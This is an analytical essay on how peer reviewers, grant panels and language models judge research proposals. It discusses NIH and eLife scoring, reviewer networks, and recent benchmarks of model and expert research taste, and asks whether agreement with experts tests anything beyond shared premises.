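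eLife's definitions also affect what a significance rating can reveal about premises. "Valuable" findings have implications for a subfield, and "important" ones have implications beyond it. A reviewer could truthfully call a paper on candidate genes for depression valuable, because other people working on candidate genes would have to take account of it, while believing that the whole subfield rested on a mistake. Hardwicke and colleagues note that the scale has no negative word for significance. This may be because editors choose which submissions to send for review, partly by asking whether the reviews will be valuable to the scientific community, as *How and why eLife selects papers for peer review* explains. But it leaves the sceptical reviewer without a way to say that the findings don't matter.

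### What decides a grant

Funders have to judge research before it has results. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, used to have reviewers score every application for significance, approach, innovation, investigators and environment. The approach score covered the plan of work, so it mostly measured craft. For applications that reached a panel discussion, reviewers also gave an overall score for likely impact.

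In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed 123,707 applications from 2010 to 2013. The overall score correlated more strongly with approach (0.84) than with significance (0.68). With the other criteria held constant, a one-point improvement in approach, on a nine-point scale, was associated with a 7.6-point improvement in the overall score, which runs from 10 to 90, compared with 3.4 points for significance. The odds of funding were 6.2 times as high for each one-point improvement in approach and 2.1 times as high for each one-point improvement in significance.

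Reviewers' judgments of impact followed their opinion of the plan much more closely than their opinion of the problem, which could support the craft view. But the analysis only measures what explained reviewers' scores, and nobody checked those scores against what the research later achieved. The reviewers may also have formed an overall impression first and then chosen scores for the separate criteria to match it.

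The applicants had also already chosen problems they thought the NIH would consider significant, and specialists in similar research judged their applications. Most people in such a group share the same broad premises, so craft will explain more of the differences, as it did within a single agenda in the earlier model. NIH approach scores did vary more than significance scores, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 1.2. An agency deciding whether to fund an entire field can't conclude from these figures that significance matters less.

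Significance and approach scores had a correlation of 0.72, so reviewers rarely thought an application had an excellent plan for an unimportant problem. This may be partly because people who plan well also choose better problems, or reviewers may have let one judgment affect the other, as ACL's may have done. Applications submitted for a second time had better average scores for both approach (3.7 versus 4.5, where lower is better) and significance (2.7 versus 3.2). Unlike eLife's figures, these don't follow the same work through revision, and applicants with hopeless first scores may not have tried again.

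For applications due from 25 January 2025, NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* has reviewers give one score for importance (significance and innovation) and another for rigor and feasibility. Reviewers no longer score the investigators and their institution, and judge only whether the team and institution have the expertise and resources for the project. The NIH hopes this will reduce the influence of reputation. Reviewers still give a single score for overall impact, and decide for themselves how to weigh the other criteria in it.

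For the new importance score, reviewers must consider how much an answer would matter, but also the rationale for the study and whether the scientific background justifies it, which amounts to checking its premises. A low score could therefore mean that the answer wouldn't matter much, or that it would matter enormously but the premise is probably false. In the model's terms, the score combines part of *c*, the value of the project if its premises hold, with *p*, the probability that they do. A funder who disagrees with the reviewers about the premise can't tell from the score how important they thought the question was.

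Premises affect the score for rigor too. Reviewers must judge whether the sample is large enough, which depends on how large an effect they expect, as in the candidate-gene studies of depression. Two excellent statisticians could give the same plan very different scores for rigor if one expected a large effect and the other a small one. They would agree only if the form specified which effect size to assume.

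Importance also affects the feasibility score. Under the feasibility instructions, when it is uncertain whether a study can succeed, reviewers should ask whether its potential for major advances makes up for the uncertainty. This is a sensible way to choose what to fund, but it gives reviewers who think the advance would be major a reason to give the same risky plan a better feasibility score.

### Reviewers from the same school

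PLOS ONE reviewers don't score importance, so their own scientific views can affect a review only through their judgment of validity. Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for such an effect by measuring how closely each reviewer was connected to a manuscript's authors through shared publications. A reviewer who has written a paper with an author is one step away, and one who has written only with that author's co-authors is two steps away.

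Reviewers scored a manuscript about 0.11 points higher for each step closer, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), so two steps would add about 0.22 points. In a well-known study of Swedish medical fellowships, reviewers gave applicants from their own institution the same 0.22-point bonus, on a slightly longer scale. The effect at PLOS ONE is small compared with the usual disagreement between reviewers, but it always favours the same people, so more reviews from the same circle won't cancel it out.

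Teplitskiy and colleagues think reviewers give higher scores to people close to them in the network because they belong to the same "school of thought", with shared assumptions about theory and method. They approve of each other's work because it fits what they already believe. Favouritism towards friends doesn't explain all the evidence, since reviewers two steps away also gave higher scores than those three or more steps away, and neither group has much to gain from helping the authors.

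If that is right, it is a serious problem for the craft view, because reviewers told to consider only validity still gave higher scores to work from their own school. But Teplitskiy and colleagues did not measure the schools directly, and had no independent measure of whether the manuscripts were valid. Close reviewers may have been too generous, or distant ones too harsh, perhaps because they understood the methods less well and had more unfounded doubts. At ACL, when a paper studied a language other than English, reviewers who knew the language were about 11 percentage points more likely to give the paper a passing soundness score than reviewers who didn't. Knowing the language may have made them lenient, or the other reviewers may have been suspicious of work they couldn't check.

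Journals usually deal with personal connections by excluding an author's close colleagues as reviewers. That may prevent favours, but it won't balance the schools of thought, because a reviewer who has never met the author can share all the author's assumptions. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different parts of the network. An editor who does this will probably get more disagreement. The editor will then have to read the reviews to tell whether a distant reviewer has noticed a mistake that the author's school overlooks or is only objecting to the school.

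### Judging by the applicant's standards

Some reviewers say they try to judge work by the standards of the people who produced it. *Fairness as Appropriateness* (Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow, 2009) drew on 81 interviews about twelve panels that awarded fellowships in the social sciences and humanities. The panellists came from different disciplines and often disagreed about what makes research good. Some scholars in these fields want researchers to test hypotheses with formal models, while others doubt that these methods can prove anything about society. Some also want researchers to explain how their own identity and politics shaped their theories.

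The panellists described a fair decision as one that used the standards most appropriate to the proposal's field. Other writers on fair review had supposed that panels would agree on general criteria and apply them to everyone. The panellists thought it unfair, for example, to reject a historian's proposal for lacking a hypothesis test if historians don't normally use such tests. Mallard and colleagues call this approach "cognitive contextualization". It is close to conditional assessment, because the panellist sets aside a personal view of how research should work and asks whether the proposal is good of its kind.

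This shows that experienced judges consider conditional assessment possible and fair, which the scoring systems don't show. It is weaker evidence that they can do it well. The interviewers relied mainly on panellists' own accounts, usually given within days or weeks of the meeting, and nearly all the panellists thought their panel had been fair and had found the best proposals. Participants in the experiments on prior beliefs might well have called their own ratings fair too. Mallard and colleagues also describe three occasions when panellists broke the rule.

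Assessors can also accept a discipline's standards more easily than an agenda's premises. An economist can accept that historians work from archives without changing any beliefs about the world. An assessor who grants for the sake of argument that jailbreaks will soon do serious harm, or that common genes have large effects on depression, may be reasoning from a claim they think is false. And the panel can't use each field's own standards to decide whether a historian or an economist should get the last fellowship.

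## How experts and language models rank research proposals

A review form rarely shows why two reviewers disagreed. They may hold different premises, or one of them may have skipped a paragraph. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers arguing about research proposals, which made it possible to count their reasons for disagreeing. They made the recordings while building a test of whether language models can judge such proposals, because people may soon want models to do much of the safety research.

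### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 work out what questions might have led to those proposals, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

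Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the results, with four assigned to each question. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on direction (the problem, research question and intended result), approach (the plan of work) and overall quality. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

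Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence agreed 68% of the time with those of people who had not been in the same discussion. Partners therefore could not have raised this figure just by persuading each other.

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which went from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence. But the researchers seem to have become better at judging which of their preferences others would share, since strongly confident preferences agreed 59% of the time before the discussions and 68% afterward. Averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57%, so the improvement did not come just from cancelling out random errors. The 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, however, and the true figure could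 easily be ten points higher or lower.

Conference reviewers also disagree a great deal, but they usually have a whole paper to read. These researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter in a forum discussion of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

### Why the researchers disagreed

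Baig and colleagues found 129 disagreements in the transcripts and gave each one a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different empirical beliefs, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
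| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other causes | just under 20% |

Disagreements about empirical beliefs are disagreements about premises, but disagreements about how much weight to give each consideration are harder to classify. In one discussion, one researcher preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step that later work could build on, while the other thought it unoriginal and preferred a different one, and they agreed to disagree. People can have such a dispute without disagreeing about any fact, and it may come from different values or just from different habits of adding up pros and cons. Different premises therefore caused at least 23% of the disagreements, and perhaps over 40% if most disputes about weights were really about what matters.

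Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work caused another 32% of the disagreements. Defenders of both the premise view and the craft view would want to clear these up before judging whose taste was better. When two experts disagree about a proposal, a funder should therefore check that both have understood it before concluding that they hold different beliefs about the world.

These percentages are rough. The language model Fable 5 summarised the disagreements, drew up the list of causes and assigned one main cause to each disagreement, even when it had several. For example, a researcher might doubt that a technique would generalise because they had not read the paper showing that it does.

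The sample also makes premises look less important than they probably are in AI safety as a whole. All ten researchers did experimental work and came through two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation. They were asked to judge as mentors on the Anthropic programme would, and to favour work that would help make very powerful AI go well. Someone who thought experiments on today's models were useless for this purpose probably wouldn't have taken part. The researchers therefore nearly shared an agenda, and premises explain less of the difference between people who share one.

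Even so, empirical beliefs were the most common cause of the researchers' disagreements. This gives the premise view some support, but the beliefs included narrow ones, such as whether a technique would work outside the setting where someone had tried it. A defender of the craft view could say that craft consists of good judgment about techniques. The disagreements therefore don't settle which view better explains research taste.

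The researchers scored direction and approach separately, but their instructions said that the two scores typically correlate. The instructions also told them to concentrate on the overall score, which would normally be an average of the other two. If the direction and approach scores rose and fell together, we couldn't tell whether the researchers' opinion of the problem had swayed their judgment of the plan or whether they had just followed the instructions.

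### Can models predict what the experts prefer?

For their test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher had strong confidence after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. A model gets a pair right if it picks the proposal the researcher preferred.

Other experts would agree with the researcher who supplied the answer an estimated 77% of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate uses a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with that person. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so a model's result depends heavily on how well it predicts that person's choices.

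The 19 models tested scored between 41% and 60%. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 (59%) and Grok 4.5 (58%), while Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. These results date from August 2026, so newer models may do better.

With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that the best of them reached 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

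The comparison with 77% also favours the experts, who had discussed the proposals with a partner while the models had not. When a commenter raised this on the forum, one of the study's authors agreed it would be fairer to say that models did worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion. We also cannot compare the models' scores with the 53% from before the discussions, because that figure includes many pairs of proposals that the researchers found hard to rank.

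Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all the answers were good enough. Models were given the same instructions but still tended to pick the more direct answer. On pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 chose correctly 31% of the time when the question was shown and 47% when it was hidden. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points across five leading models, though there were only 18 such pairs.

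Baig and colleagues also separately asked those five models which proposal in each pair was more important. The models' answers correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with their own preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the experts' preferences. Their ratings of novelty, however, correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the experts' preferences and had little correlation with the models' own.

The models preferred the projects they thought would matter most for safety, and the experts often preferred others. The models may have a poor picture of what would make AI safer, or the experts may. The experts may also have given importance little weight because ten minutes is not long enough to judge it. A defender of the premise view would want to know which explanation is right, but the test can't show this because it counts every departure from the expert's choice as an error.

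### The same scores and opposite choices

If two experts differ only in how they weigh a proposal's qualities, we should be able to describe each one's taste as a set of weights. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, mainly for quantum computing research. In their system, a language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 for generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity (how convincingly it promises to save computing resources). The system uses the same scores for every researcher and represents each one's taste as a formula that turns those scores into a preference.

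To compare proposals A and B, the system subtracts B's six scores from A's, which gives the differences *x*₁ to *x*₆. The researcher should prefer A if

*U* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆ + *R*

is greater than zero. Each weight *w* represents how much the researcher cares about one criterion. *R* is the sum of adjustments from conditional rules, which give a proposal extra credit or a penalty if it has some particular feature.

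For example, suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, B scores 1 for novelty and 3 for generality, and they are otherwise equal. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and generality a weight of 0.2 has a *U* of 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 and prefers A. With the weights swapped, *U* is −0.8 and the researcher prefers B. If this second researcher also gives 1 point of extra credit to anything that would run on existing machines, and only A would, *U* becomes 0.2 and they switch to A. (These numbers are invented.)

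Seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. Fan and colleagues started with a formula meant to represent the field's preferences, adjusted it to each researcher using 15 of the pairs, and tested it on the other ten. Two of the researchers saw the same ten test pairs and made opposite choices on five of them. A single formula for the whole field predicts the same choice for both, so it is wrong about one of them on each of those five pairs. Giving the formula personal weights correctly predicted both choices on one of the five, and adding personal rules raised this to three.

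Personal formulas helped much less on average. The field's formula scored 0.680 across the seven researchers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more. Personal weights left this score unchanged, and rules raised it to 0.693, a gain of about one comparison in 70. Even for the two researchers who disagreed, a personal formula raised correct predictions from four to eight for one but lowered them from seven to six for the other. Most of what can be predicted about these researchers' taste may be common to the field, or 15 comparisons may be too few to learn what is personal.

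The formula also can't represent disagreement about the scores themselves. Suppose a researcher thinks that a proposal's promised savings depend on hardware that nobody will be able to build. She would give it a low score for algorithmic complexity where the language model gave it a high one. Because the system treats the model's score as hers, it can account for her choice only by changing her weights or adding a rule. A reader might then conclude that she doesn't care much about saving resources, when she actually doubts the premise that the hardware can be built. In *TASTE*, researchers disagreed about empirical beliefs at least as often as about weights, so this mistake could be common.

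The definition of importance is also a problem, because it would give no credit to a researcher who has correctly noticed a danger or an opportunity that everyone else has missed. To get a 3, a proposal must address something that, for instance, an authoritative survey or roadmap treats as a central open problem. If there is no clear evidence that the field wants the problem solved, the score is 0.

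The field's formula has the same bias. Fan and colleagues fitted it to the verdicts of three language models that had seen how each piece of research turned out, including how often others cited it and whether they adopted its methods. This is a sensible way to learn what the field came to value. Fan and colleagues also tested the whole system with 20 researchers in several disciplines, who engaged more with the proposals it recommended than with those from a simpler system. They note that this measures whether people found the proposals useful to explore, not whether pursuing them would produce worthwhile results.

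### The field's problems without its approaches

Judging other people's proposals is only part of taste, since a researcher must also come up with projects. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. The models could search papers published up to the end of 2025. Zhong and colleagues then compared the proposals with papers researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

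Even researchers in the same area seldom have the same idea, so the study used the similarity among 2026 papers as its baseline. The models' proposals matched those papers about 26% as well as the papers matched one another in the sources they cited, and 18% as well in their ideas.

Zhong and colleagues had a language model compare the ideas part by part to see where they differed. The table shows the share of 2026 papers on machine-learning systems that had a match for each part, either among the other 2026 papers or among proposals by two of the models. These models had been given a topic to work on.

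| | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Both models matched problems and motivations far more often than approaches and plans. So did the human researchers, because an approach is more specific than a problem and two people are less likely to propose the same one. Dividing each model's match rate by the human rate gives a fairer comparison. By this measure, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached about 6% of the human level on problems and less than 1% on research plans. The drop is less clear for Llama 4 Scout, which across the four areas stayed at roughly a third of the human level on every part.

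The models had fewer chances to match because each set of proposals in the table contained only 300, compared with 5,188 human papers on machine-learning systems. But when Zhong and colleagues had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, the matches still plateaued well below the human level.

In one of their examples, a paper and a proposal take different approaches to the same problem. Some language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. If an expert isn't already in fast memory, loading it causes a delay. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that chooses between experts so that it would favour those it had used recently. The proposal was to leave the model unchanged, try to predict which experts it would need, and load them early.

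The models found the field's problems more easily than what Hamming calls attacks, or ways to approach them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models' taste is limited less by knowing what to work on than by deciding how to pursue it. This fits the craft view, which emphasizes the many decisions that remain after choosing a problem. But a model can learn which problems researchers in a field care about by reading their recent papers. Finding those problems shows that it has picked up the field's premises, and a newcomer could do the same in a field that had gone badly wrong.

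The reviewers' ratings also show that proposing the same ideas as human researchers is different from proposing good ones. Eleven reviewers scored 96 model proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but it received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. With only about 16 proposals per model, the exact ratings are unreliable, but the gap between these two models is large.

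Zhong and colleagues also asked whether proposals that matched no 2026 paper might be good ideas that the field had overlooked. Reviewers rated these proposals 26 points below unmatched papers for expected success, while the gap between matched proposals and matched papers was 15 points. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the unmatched proposals were weaker.

That is probably true of most of them, but the reviews were a poor way to find overlooked opportunities. The reviewers guessed that a machine had written 86% of the proposals, compared with 39% of the papers, and may have given the proposals lower scores for that reason. The papers also described work that had gone well enough for someone to publish it, while nobody had tried the proposals. If an idea is overlooked because the field holds a false premise, reviewers who share that premise will expect the idea to fail.

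### Training a model on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, took the community's verdict as the definition of taste. For them, taste is the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure a paper's impact by the citations it can expect to receive:

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

Here *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations that paper *p* receives in year *t*, and E is the expected value. In this sense, one paper is better than another if its total is higher.

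They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and about the same time, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A language model read the titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about which paper had more citations, and received a reward if it was right. Before training, one medium-sized model chose correctly 69.7% of the time. Afterwards it managed 82.7%, slightly better than the much larger GPT-5.4. (A choice counted only if the model made it in both orders, so that it could not succeed by favouring whichever paper came first.)

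The improvement carried over to papers from 2025, after the training data ended, where accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Training also made the model more accurate at predicting which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received better review scores (from 76.8% to 88.5%) and which of two papers attracted more attention online (from 78.1% to 86.3%). Training still helped when both papers were linked to the same academic, so the model had not just learned to recognise prestigious authors or institutions.

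These figures are much higher than those in *TASTE*, but the task was easier. The model learned from hundreds of thousands of examples, the papers described finished work, and one paper in each pair was a clear winner. Tong and colleagues showed that a model can learn a research community's preferences well when it has enough examples of them.

They interpret the model's success at predicting review scores and online attention as evidence that it learned something general about scientific value. It may have, since reviewers and citing authors both have reasons to reward good work. But reviewers, citing authors and many of the people who discuss papers online belong to the same communities. If they share a false premise, work that depends on it will score higher on citations, reviews and online attention, and a model that learns to predict one of these will get better at predicting the others.

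Tong and colleagues support their definition with the philosopher David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. This is a reasonable view of poetry, since it is hard to say what merit a poem could have if no qualified judge would ever recognise it, but a theory about the causes of depression can be false however many psychiatrists admire it. Under the citation definition, someone who preferred the heavily cited 2003 paper on SLC6A4 to a more careful but little-cited one had excellent taste, and even articles that cited the 2003 paper to dispute it count as evidence of that taste.

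Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of the untrained version for 81.5% of the papers used as starting points. Nobody carried out the ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's judgments may not reflect the ideas' real potential. They also call citations an imperfect signal, mainly because some important papers attract few at first. A more serious danger is that a model trained this way will learn to propose the kinds of ideas that researchers in its field already tend to cite.

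### Agreeing with a field that may be wrong

All of these studies score judges by how well they agree with a research community's expert preferences, later papers or citations. The scores can therefore show whether a judge shares the community's premises, but not whether those premises are correct.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of proposals. In 60 of them, one proposal is so much better executed that every expert prefers it. In the other 40, the choice depends on a premise that nine out of ten experts accept. A randomly chosen expert supplies the answer for each pair. A model that judges execution perfectly and accepts the premise will get about 60 + 36 = 96 pairs right. A model that judges execution just as well but rejects the premise will get about 60 + 4 = 64. These scores would be the same whether the premise was true or false.

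If the premise was false, the test would give the lower score to the model with the more accurate view of the world. An AI company that trained its models to do well on such a test would teach them that false premise. The same problem arises when assessors reward premises they share, but it would be larger here because one trained model could judge thousands of proposals.

Baig and colleagues openly rely on human judgment, arguing that it has to serve as the ground truth for the research that is hardest to check. They asked researchers to concentrate on areas where they could form preferences that an experienced colleague would agree with. In the main version of the test, they told each model to predict a particular researcher's taste instead of using its own. When they asked models for their own opinion, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%, with no consistent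 pattern across models. These opinions were still marked right only if they matched the researcher's.

Agreement with experts is still some evidence of good judgment. If a field's premises are mostly well supported, a judge who agrees with its experts will usually be right, and one who agrees with them no more often than chance has probably misunderstood something. Tests of agreement are least informative where the broad premises are in doubt, as they often are in AI safety.

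Testing only craft reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise proposals with workable methods, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from ICLR submissions. Zhong and colleagues cite the results as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound. People with rival agendas are more likely to agree about soundness in this sense than about importance. But the correct answers came from ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, and reviewers can be too generous to methods that their own school takes for granted.

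Carrying out the proposals would provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Zhong and colleagues mention experiments by Chenglei Si and others, in which experts at first rated language models' ideas above human researchers', but the advantage narrowed once people had carried the ideas out. So experts can misjudge which proposals are better in ways that a few months of work will reveal.

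Such results test narrow premises better than broad ones. A new defence against jailbreaks might work as its inventors predicted even if jailbreaks never do serious harm. Still, some of the empirical disagreements in *TASTE* were about how well a technique would generalise, which experiments could often settle directly. Someone who ran them could score each researcher by whether their belief was true, instead of by how many colleagues shared it. Other disagreements were about how future AI systems will behave, so the researchers would have to write down their predictions and check them later.
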